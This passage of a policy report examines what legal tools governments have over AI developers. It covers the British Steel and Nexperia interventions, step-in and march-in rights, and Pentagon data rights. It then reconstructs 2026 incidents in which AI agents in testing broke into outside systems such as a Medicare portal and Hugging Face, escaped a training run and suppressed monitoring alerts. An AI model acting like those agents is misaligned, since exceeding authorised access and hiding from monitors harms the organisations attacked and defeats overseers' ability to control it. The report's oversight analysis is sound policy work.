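The government had no easy way to give the plant back. Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China* reports that the government had provided £484 million in working capital by May 2026, while its talks with Jingye over a long-term plan failed. The National Audit Office put the cost at around £1.3 million a day, according to Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* (2026). Parliament then passed a second law, and the state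 took ownership on 16 July 2026.

An independent assessor will decide how much compensation Jingye receives. Business Secretary Peter Kyle said it might be nothing, according to NDTV's *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye* (2026). Jingye has demanded full compensation for its investment losses. The emergency powers kept the furnaces running but could not make the plant profitable or secure a private buyer.

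### Running a reactor after revoking its licence

If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revokes a reactor's licence, Section 188 of the US Atomic Energy Act lets it order the government to take possession of the plant and run it when "public convenience and necessity" require. The commission must first consult other regulators with authority over the plant, and the government must pay just compensation. The government can operate the reactor for as long as the need lasts or until someone obtains a new licence.

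This power makes it easier to revoke a licence when a region depends on the plant's electricity, but the commission appears never to have used it. Reactor operators need personal licences for the plant where they work, so the government would have to persuade most of the existing ones to stay. Keeping a reactor running would also make little sense if the regulator had revoked its licence because the reactor itself was unsafe. Section 188 is more useful when the owner is unfit but the plant is sound, and the same distinction would apply to AI.

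### The Dutch order at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, bought it in the late 2010s. Factories in Germany and Britain make most of its silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut them into chips, then package and test the chips. The European and Asian factories therefore depended on each other.

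Nexperia had been discussing security concerns with the Dutch economy ministry since late 2023. In September 2025, the ministry received reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. On 30 September, Economy Minister Vincent Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which is meant to secure supplies for an emergency. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), no minister had used the Act in this way before.

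The law firm Loyens & Loeff summarises the order as a one-year ban on changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel. The minister, Karremans, told parliament that he could block decisions that might harm the company's production, knowledge or survival, while normal production continued (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). Newspapers called this a seizure of the company, which Karremans denied. In this report's terms, he had a veto right but could not appoint managers or run a factory.

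A court did replace the management. On 1 October, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate the company. Within a week, the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owned the shares but no longer controlled the shareholder vote. The remaining share let it attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

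The government insists that it did not decide on these measures, and the court has said that the minister's order played no role in its later ruling. In practice, the order still depended on the court. A member of the Dutch lower house asked whether the 1952 law would have been enough without the court's decision. It probably would not have been, because it let the minister block a harmful transfer but left the chief executive in his post.

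### The break with the Chinese factories

On 4 October, China began to require licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda had to stop making some models. Nexperia's head office then stopped supplying wafers to its Chinese factory. The head office accused local managers of ignoring instructions, and they blamed it for disrupting production, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

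The head office also controlled the computer systems. John Chang, who runs Nexperia's Chinese business, later recalled that its systems went offline and it lost access to head-office data, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article on a Chinese state website. The Chinese unit built its own systems and signed contracts with local wafer makers.

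China began to allow exports again after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. In the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's second *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he cited the Chinese export permits, the court's measures and the end of the behaviour that had prompted the order. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

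The company remained divided after the order was suspended. In February 2026, the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes careless handling of a conflict of interest, signs that Zhang had stopped following agreements with the ministry, and a rift between the Chinese business and the rest of the group. In October, the head office said it had asked for financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries and received no substantive answer, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

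Each side has gone to court in its home country. In August, a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, as well as Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units in Amsterdam for $2 billion, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

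On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber went further, ordering Wingtech to withdraw two claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. It also allowed the court-appointed managers to look for new investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that most of these duties carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, capped at €100 million per duty and €300 million in total. A daily fine would reach the €100 million cap after 20 days. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

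### What the Dutch intervention achieved

Karremans argues that Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared without his order. The court's findings make that more believable, although its investigation is not finished. The European factories have stayed open, and by July 2026 Nexperia was offering customers more capacity each week, according to *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026).

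But the minister also wanted Europe and China to keep depending on each other's factories, because that made supplies safer. Both sides are now removing that dependence. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Chang claims that the Chinese supply chain is complete and that delivery times for some parts have fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026). Zhang may have been planning such a split anyway, so how much of it the Dutch caused is unclear.

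The intervention may also prove expensive. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that Zhang is demanding €8 billion in damages from the Dutch government. Wingtech has raised the possibility of a claim under an investment treaty, but neither has won anything so far.

A government that took over an AI developer could also fail to gain control of its foreign operations. Dutch orders governed the parent company, but local managers controlled the staff and machines in Dongguan. A developer's foreign data centre might keep running a copy of a model after the government took over the head office. The head office could cut off the data centre's access to central systems, as Nexperia's apparently did, but this would not erase a copy that the foreign staff already controlled.

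### What a state would need to run an AI developer

A rail takeover worked because the state got nearly everything the service needed on the same day. A government taking over a frontier AI developer would find it harder to get everything it needed.

| Requirement | Where it usually is | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Encrypted storage, often in a cloud company's data centre | There is no model to run |
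| Access keys | Security systems that a few employees control | Officials cannot decrypt the weights or lock others out |
| Software | The developer's own code, with parts from other suppliers | The model cannot serve users, and its filters and monitoring may stop |
| Cloud contracts | Agreements between the developer and the owners of the chips | The owners may refuse to supply computing power |
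| Engineers who stay | The developer's staff, who are free to resign | Faults and new attacks go unrepaired |

The state would need agreements with the cloud companies as well as the developer, because a cloud contract might otherwise end when the developer becomes insolvent, just when the administrator needs it. Designing Buildings' *Step-in rights in construction contracts* explains that in building projects, every relevant contract must let a new party step in, or a supplier could refuse to work for it.

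Engineers are probably the hardest to keep. A train driver has few other employers nearby, but a senior AI engineer could have an offer from a rival within days, and a takeover might make her shares in the old company worthless. Bonuses would help, and paying 200 essential people $1 million each to stay for six months would cost $200 million, less than four days of the computing bill in the earlier example. Some might still leave on principle, particularly if the government meant to remove safeguards they had built.

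A data centre that only rents out chips would be easier to take over. The state would need its technicians, power supply and equipment, and could hire another operator if the technicians left. But customers may hold the encryption keys to their own data, so officials could control the building and still be unable to read or run the models stored there.

### Service, security or shutdown

A step-in right is best suited to keeping a service running. If the staff stay and someone pays the bills, an existing model can answer questions for months without new training. It would slowly fall behind its rivals, and engineers would need to update its safeguards as attackers found ways around them. The government should therefore find a buyer early, as British ministers did for Bulb but failed to do for British Steel.

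A contractual step-in right is a poor way to secure model weights because the notice and cure period would warn anyone who wanted to copy them, and copying takes only minutes over a fast connection. Officials would do better with an urgent court order or a statutory power they could use without notice, as Karremans did. Even then, they could secure the copies they found but might be unable to prove that no others existed.

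A contract could also have an independent custodian hold an encrypted copy of the weights and software and release it to the state if the developer failed. Companies already make such arrangements for ordinary software. The extra copy would help keep the service running, but it would make theft slightly more likely.

Shutting a model down requires less than running it. The state needs to cut off access, cancel keys, preserve records for investigators and give hospitals or other critical users time to switch. If the developer is willing and able to take these steps, an order to stop is simpler than a takeover. Step-in becomes useful if the developer has collapsed, refuses to act or has lost control of its systems. In the last case, officials could shut down only the copies they could find, and would depend on the same engineers who had lost control.

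While in charge, the state could meet a hold request by not releasing the next model, and could order the staff to carry out a change request. But a contract would normally limit the state to dealing with the failure that triggered the step-in, such as an insolvency or an outage, and a disagreement about safeguards is neither. A minister who used a brief takeover to remove a safeguard would probably face a lawsuit, unless a statute gave the minister powers as broad as those in the British Steel case.

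No published contract for AI infrastructure appears to give a government the right to run a data centre or a model when its operator fails. The Energy Department's terms for Oak Ridge come closest, but they cover only the site and its buildings, not the chips, the software, the customers' keys or the staff.

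## March-in rights and government data rights

A government that helped pay for an invention or a piece of software may already have a licence to use it, or a right to make the owner license it to someone else, so it may not need to take over the company that made it. US law gives the government such rights over patents from publicly funded research and over data and software that contractors deliver. How far these rights extend depends mainly on who paid for the work.

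### The Bayh-Dole bargain

Before 1980, US agencies often kept the rights to inventions they had funded. Congress came to believe that this discouraged companies from developing the inventions, because a company that paid for years of testing could not stop rivals from copying the result. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities, other non-profits and small businesses keep their patents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*, President Reagan told agencies in 1983 to treat large companies the same way where other laws allowed it. In return, the government gets a permanent, royalty-free licence to use each invention or have a contractor use it on its behalf.

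The Bayh-Dole Act covers inventions conceived or first made to work during work under a federal funding agreement. National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison* advises companies to develop their key technology with non-federal money first, so that the government has no rights in it.

The government can also "march in", which means requiring the patent's owner or exclusive licensee to license the invention to another company on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. U.S. Code's *March-in rights*, the text of 35 U.S.C. § 203, gives four grounds:

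1. The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, or is not expected to take them within a reasonable time.
2. The owner and its licensees are not reasonably satisfying a health or safety need.
3. They are not reasonably satisfying a requirement for public use in federal regulations.
4. A company with exclusive US rights has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained that promise or a waiver.

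March-in is a directive right, because the agency can order a licence that the owner never proposed. It covers only the patent, so the new licensee can use the invention without being sued but does not get the owner's unpatented know-how, software or staff.

### How long a march-in would take

eCFR's *Exercise of march-in rights* sets out the procedure. The agency first writes to the owner and asks for informal talks. If the owner does not respond within 30 days, the agency may begin formal proceedings. If the two sides talk, the agency then has 120 days to begin proceedings or drop the matter.

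Formal proceedings start with a notice that sets out the facts and the fields of use in which the agency may require a licence. The owner has 30 days to object. If the owner raises a genuine dispute about the facts, an official must investigate, and the owner can bring lawyers, call witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. The agency head then has 90 days to decide. If the agency misses that deadline, the case ends and the agency cannot march in later on the same facts and reasons.

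A case that used all the time allowed at each stage would take about nine months, plus time for fact-finding. The owner would then have 60 days from the decision to petition the US Court of Federal Claims. The statute suspends an order during an appeal only if the order rests on the first or third ground, so under the statute alone, an order to meet a health or safety need could take effect at once. The regulation, however, suspends every order until all appeals end. The Commerce Department, which is responsible for the regulation, could remove this extra delay without a new law.

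### The petitions

Agencies had received about a dozen requests to march in and declined them all, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (February 2026). No agency has announced a march-in since.

In 1997, the biotechnology company CellPro asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to march in on patents held by Johns Hopkins University so that CellPro could keep selling a device for separating stem cells. NIH refused. According to Knowledge Ecology International's *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*, the refusal led to CellPro's bankruptcy and the loss of a device that some cancer doctors preferred. In the same account, the case's one benefit was that NIH kept Johns Hopkins from enforcing a court order against CellPro's device until regulators had approved a competing one. Knowledge Ecology International is not a neutral source, because it campaigns for march-ins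 and has filed its own petitions, but the episode suggests that a petition can influence a patent owner even when it fails.

Most later petitions concerned drug prices. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, notes that a consumer group and members of Congress asked NIH to march in on patents for Norvir, an HIV drug whose maker had raised its price about fivefold. NIH again refused.

Petitioners made the same argument about Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug based on University of California research funded by NIH and the Pentagon. The drug could cost an uninsured American as much as $178,000 a year. The Act defines "practical application" to include making an invention's benefits available to the public "on reasonable terms", and the petitioners argued that this price was not reasonable. NIH replied in 2023 that the drug was widely available and had treated 200,000 patients over a decade, according to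 the Association of American Medical Colleges. The government also doubted that a march-in would lower the price in time, because the proceedings would be long and the patents had only a few years left.

Successive administrations have disagreed about whether price can justify marching in. In January 2021, the Commerce Department proposed a rule against marching in solely because of what a company charged, but it dropped that provision from the final rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024) describes. In December 2023, it published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price under the first two grounds. About 91 percent of almost 52,000 public comments supported the draft, but all 52 comments from universities opposed it because universities feared that companies would stop licensing university inventions.

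The department had not finalised the guidance by December 2025 and had no timetable. Even a final version would not bind agencies. GAO also cites a study of 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022, which found that only 18 had federal funding disclosed in all their patents. For the other drugs, a march-in would leave at least one patent blocking competitors.

Several people told GAO that march-in rights are useful as leverage to get inventions to market. That is plausible when an owner has neglected an invention, because the first ground clearly applies. The threat is less credible when the owner's product is already on sale, because agencies have repeatedly treated availability as enough.

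### Harvard

The Trump administration tried to use march-in rights as leverage in its wider dispute with Harvard University. On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president that the university had breached its obligations on federally funded research, according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025). He announced an immediate review and said the department had begun a march-in process that could let it license or take ownership of Harvard's patents, according to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*.

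Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* lists three alleged breaches: late disclosure of inventions and late decisions about keeping title, failure to favour American manufacturing, and failure to put inventions to practical use. The last two correspond to grounds for a march-in. The first could support a government claim to ownership, a separate and in some ways harsher remedy because the university would lose the patent rather than have to share it.

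Lutnick's march-in threat had a basic legal weakness. Only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, and most of Harvard's federal research money comes from NIH, which is part of a different department. Lisa Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, told Higher Ed Dive that there was "no articulation of any legal theory" and that the motive seemed political. Justin Mendoza, who favours march-ins to lower drug prices, also thought the letter was too vague because it didn't identify any product that was overpriced or in short supply.

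GAO's finding means the department had not marched in on any Harvard patent by February 2026, six months after the letter. Neither side has announced an outcome since. Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026) still advises recipients of federal money to review their patents, because the administration seems willing to threaten march-in as leverage.

In September 2025, Lutnick suggested that the government instead receive up to half of universities' royalties from such patents. Chan and Tierney (2026), in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal*, point out that this would be a claim on cash rather than ownership. It would give the government no say over who uses an invention.

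### Using a patent first and paying later

Another law, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, lets the US government use any American patent without permission, regardless of who funded the invention. The owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get a court order to stop the use. A contractor has the same protection if it uses the patent for the government and with the government's authorisation or consent.

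Section 1498 is much stronger than march-in for the government's own needs, because officials need no statutory ground, hearing or prior negotiation. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, Health Secretary Tommy Thompson threatened to buy generic copies of Cipro, an antibiotic that Bayer had patented, and Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 to 95 cents a tablet. But section 1498 covers only use by or for the United States, while a march-in could let a competitor sell to everyone.

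Suppliers can't assume that the government's rights will protect them. In October 2026, Moderna failed to use Northwestern University's licence to the federal government, Moderna's customer, as a defence against the university's patent suit over Moderna's Covid-19 vaccines (Kass, 2026, *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna*).

Section 1498 also covers copyright, but it does not require anyone to hand over a secret. A government could not obtain a developer's weights by infringing the patent on the method that produced them.

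### Data rights in defence contracts

Under the Pentagon's procurement rules, a contractor usually keeps ownership of what it delivers, such as drawings, manuals and software. The government gets one of four standard licences, unless the two sides negotiate different terms.

| Licence | Who normally paid for development | What the government may do itself | What it may give to others |
|---|---|---|---|
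| Unlimited rights | Government | Anything | Anything, for any purpose |
| Government-purpose rights | Government and company | Anything | Copies for government work; after five years, normally for any purpose |
| Limited rights, for technical data | Company | Use and copy the data, but not manufacture from it | Very little, with exceptions such as emergency repairs |
| Restricted rights, for software | Company | Run it on one computer at a time, modify it and keep backups | Very little, with exceptions for some support contractors |

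Money counts as private unless the company charged it directly to a government contract. If a company mixes private and government money, the government gets government-purpose rights, whether its share was 5 percent or 95. Both sides are supposed to apply this test to the smallest practicable part of the product, so a company can protect a privately funded component inside a publicly funded system. The company must identify that component and mark it correctly on delivery, or the government may treat it as unrestricted.

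These four licences are meant mainly for products that companies develop for the government. The government normally gets commercial software, including publicly available products with minor changes, under the seller's usual licence, as long as that licence complies with federal law and meets the government's needs. A developer's usage policy can be part of that licence, which helps explain why the Pentagon had to negotiate for "any lawful use" clauses.

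The Pentagon can also avoid the standard terms. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was an "other transaction", a form of contract to which neither Bayh-Dole nor the usual data clauses apply automatically. The parties to such a contract can negotiate patent and data rights from the beginning.

### A model with mixed funding

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion of its own money training a model and sells access to the public. The Pentagon then hires the developer to adapt the model for planning aircraft repairs, under an ordinary contract with the standard data clauses. The Pentagon pays $6 million of the $10 million cost, and the developer pays the rest.

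The developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters the model's answers. The adapter has a billion parameters and takes up 2 gigabytes, compared with a trillion parameters and 2 terabytes for the original model. Both run on the developer's computers, and mechanics use the combined model over a network. The contract treats weights as software and the adapter as a product made for the government.

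| Part | Could the Pentagon copy it? | Could it modify it? | Could it give it to a rival developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Only if the developer's licence allows | Only if the licence allows | Only if the licence allows |
| Adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes, for government work; after five years, for any purpose |
| Test reports required by the contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Pentagon's own repair records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
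| Filters and software that serve the model | Only if the licence allows | Only if the licence allows | Only if the licence allows |

The Pentagon has the right to give a rival the adapter, but the adapter works only with the original weights. The repair records and test reports would probably help more, because the rival could use them to adapt its own model.

The Pentagon also needs a copy before it can use any of these rights. If the contract requires only access over a network, the developer does not have to deliver the adapter. If officials include a standard clause in the contract, the Pentagon can order software produced under it until three years after the work ends, paying only for conversion and delivery. That clause would not cover the original weights, which the developer produced before the contract.

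The answer is less clear if the engineers retrain the whole model, because public and private money would then have funded the same trillion weights. The Pentagon could claim government-purpose rights in the new version because nobody can separate the two contributions. The developer could argue that the original model already worked before the contract and that the government's rights extend only to the changes. The procurement rules do not mention weights, and their definition of software excludes databases, so the parties could also dispute whether weights count as software. Both sides would do better to settle the question in the contract.

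### Why these rights reach little of frontier AI

March-in works best when a patent is the main obstacle to making a product. A drug company with a licence to a patented compound can often make the drug, but a company with a licence to a patented training method would still need the developer's data, code, engineers and computing power to reproduce the model.

Developers also seldom patent the most valuable parts of a frontier model. A patent application has to disclose how an invention works, whereas a developer can keep its weights and training methods secret indefinitely. GAO cites research suggesting that only about half of companies that do research and development patent their innovations, and that some avoid patenting their most important ones. GAO found 129,643 patents that disclosed federal funding, about a tenth of which involved computing. Some of these may cover methods that AI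 developers use, but the leading models were built mostly with private money.

None of these rights gives a government grounds to ask a company to hold back a release. March-in rights let the government open an invention to more users, and a data licence lets it use a product without stopping the owner from selling it. Even unlimited rights to a model would not let the Pentagon delay its release. To do that, a government would need a separate promise in the contract.

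The government's ability to change a model itself depends on whether it has the weights. If the Pentagon received the weights of a privately funded model under restricted rights, it could modify its own copy without having to persuade the developer, for example by training the model not to refuse certain requests. It would need engineers capable of the work. Restricted rights also limit use to one computer at a time, so the parties would probably have to negotiate that term for a model that runs across many chips. A commercial licence might forbid the changes altogether.

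### What public money could buy

A government could get much stronger rights by paying for training directly. Suppose an agency contributed $50 million to a $1 billion training run under a defence development contract with the standard clauses. That 5 percent contribution could give the government government-purpose rights in the whole model if nobody could separate the publicly funded part. A 5 percent shareholding or an ordinary loan would give it no data rights, because neither counts as paying development costs under a contract.

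A developer able to raise the other $950 million privately might refuse those terms or insist on a narrower licence. An agency would have more bargaining power over a developer that could not finish training without its money. The U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights* also allows a funding agreement to keep a university or small business from owning its inventions in "exceptional circumstances", so an agency can ask for ownership at the outset instead of relying on march-in. In either case, the agency should require delivery of the weights and the software needed to run them.

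The Energy Department's Genesis Mission could produce agreements of this kind. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to build AI models for science using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. By late December, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, had signed collaboration agreements.

The order directs the energy secretary to set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, and to prepare standard agreements for sharing data and models. It also requires security rules and vetting for outside partners. It does not give the government ownership of partners' models or a right to their weights, so its effect on any particular model depends on the later agreement.

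The department's existing agreements suggest possible terms. A company that uses a national laboratory's facilities for publishable research without paying the full cost normally gives the government unlimited rights in the technical data it first produces there. A company that pays the full cost can keep its results proprietary. In a joint research project, the laboratory can usually keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. The government's rights under these agreements cover new research and would not ordinarily extend to a model the company trained elsewhere and brought to the laboratory.

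OpenAI has already installed the weights of one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for work that includes national security research. The laboratory therefore has physical access to the weights, which ChatGPT customers do not. OpenAI's licence, which is not public, determines whether laboratory staff may retrain the model or copy it to another machine.

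## What governments could have ordered during the AI incidents of 2026

Patent and data rights would not have helped a government in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI then paused part of its work twice and shelved a new model, without any government ordering it to.

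### Who learned what, and who paused

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Eight days later, a monitoring tool flagged other OpenAI agents that were taking part in a cybersecurity test. Staff assumed the activity was part of the test and let it continue, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), which describes California's later lawsuit. An outage interrupted the tests on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted them three days later.

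Between 9 and 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The company's investigators identified about 17,600 actions by the agents, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, so the American authorities first heard of the attack from the victim. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

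On 26 August, OpenAI published its own investigation, which found that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Three outside researchers had also spent six days at OpenAI's premises, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

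OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another run reached an outside chatbot, and five days later OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

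| Incident or decision | When a government learned | What officials could order | What they did | Who paused work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare access, 19 June | 10 September | Closure of the portal, but not of OpenAI's tests | Closed the portal and set up a task force | Nobody at the time |
| Hugging Face attack, 9–13 July | By 16 July | Production of documents; a halt only through a court | Opened several inquiries | OpenAI, in August |
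| Anthropic's break-ins, announced 30 July | By 30 July | The same | Demanded documents in October | Anthropic, in August |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | By 25 September | The same | California issued a subpoena | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September | By 28 September | Export controls on the model | Took no public action | OpenAI |

The US government had one fast tool, the export order it had used against Anthropic in June. A similar order on OpenAI's unreleased models would have cut off foreign employees' access to them, but American engineers could have continued the same tests. Prosecutors would have had a difficult case, because US computer crime law generally requires intentional access, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

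### How the Medicare warning travelled

In November, the Australian government published almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the Medicare case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the case day by day.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has an internal record of it | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
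| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Staff notice the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office hears | 19 September | 4 days |

OpenAI said it spent the month between discovering the breach and sending the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

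The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and the files it reached held aggregate statistics and internal file names. But the portal stayed open for 88 days with a weakness that an attacker could have found.

The government also lost time. Its systems had not detected the intrusion, officials rated its impact "low", and nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute until a minister's aide asked about it on 19 September. Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and one planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A law requiring prompt reports would have removed most of OpenAI's 29-day delay. To prevent the nine-day delay that followed, the law would also have needed to name an office that reads reports immediately and knows whom to tell.

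### The inquiries

Fifteen US states demanded an explanation from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. A Senate committee can demand documents and witnesses but cannot order a company to stop a test.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a court to halt unfair or deceptive business practices. It had begun looking at AI companies before the Hugging Face attack became public, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. It has not announced any findings.

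Australia's parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 October. OpenAI apologised and said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A separate government task force is considering whether OpenAI broke Australian law, and the government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

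The closest thing to a federal order concerned Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said officials "immediately told" the company to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The force also declared that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that reports of this duty mention no penalty or way to check compliance. Clayton is still considering mandatory reporting rules, which suggests the duty has little legal force so far.

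California has gone furthest, filing a lawsuit on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

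Bonta wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The penalties would total $400,000 if a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, or $88 million if the judge counted every recorded action against Hugging Face. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past behaviour, according to Information Age. The court order would matter more than the penalties under either count. By late November, no court had issued such an order and no agency had announced a settlement.

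### A stake, an observer and a licence

If the US government had held a 10 percent stake in OpenAI since January 2026 on the same terms as its Intel shares, it would have had no information rights and would have had to vote with the board. It would have learned of each incident from the news. An ordinary shareholder could have demanded the company's records on 22 July and gone to court about a week later if the company refused. Such a case can take months, and winning it would give the shareholder the records but would not force the company to pause.

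A board observer would have heard only what managers told the directors. OpenAI's staff considered the 27 June alert minor, so they had no obvious reason to take it to the board. The company concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so an observer would have known one day before the public. In the Medicare case, an observer would have known almost a month before Australia did if managers had told the board in mid-August, though a duty of confidentiality might have prevented the observer from passing on the news.

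Suppose OpenAI had needed a licence with three conditions. The company would have to report any unauthorised access by its agents, to its own systems or anyone else's, within 72 hours of discovering it. The regulator could order the company to stop a test or training run immediately. After a serious incident, the company would need the regulator's consent to restart.

The outage of 4 July would have been the best chance to prevent the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's technical report attributes the outage to agents that had compromised an internal service. If the company had recognised this immediately, its report to the regulator would have been due on 7 July, the day it restarted the tests. The regulator could have refused consent then, two days before the attack began. California alleges that OpenAI had detected at least one escape by then, but it is unclear how much its staff understood.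 If they understood nothing until 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, after OpenAI had already told the public.

| What the US government would have learned | 10% passive stake | Board observer | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents were attacking other systems | 21 July | 20 July, if managers told the board | 7 July at best, 21 July at worst |
| An agent had entered the Medicare portal | 24 September | Mid-August, if managers told the board | 15 August |
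| An agent had escaped from a training run | 25 September | 20–25 September, if managers told the board | By 23 September |
| OpenAI wanted to resume training on 1 October | 23 October | Before 1 October, if the board discussed it | Before 1 October |
| Could it have compelled a pause? | No | No | Yes |

The licence would have let officials stop the tests on 21 July, four weeks before OpenAI announced its first training pause. That power would have depended largely on how the law defined an incident. California's SB 53, for example, counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but lawyers could have disputed at length whether that ground applied.

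A reporting duty also works only as well as the company's monitoring, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare access. In early October, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press.

### Whether an order would have worked better

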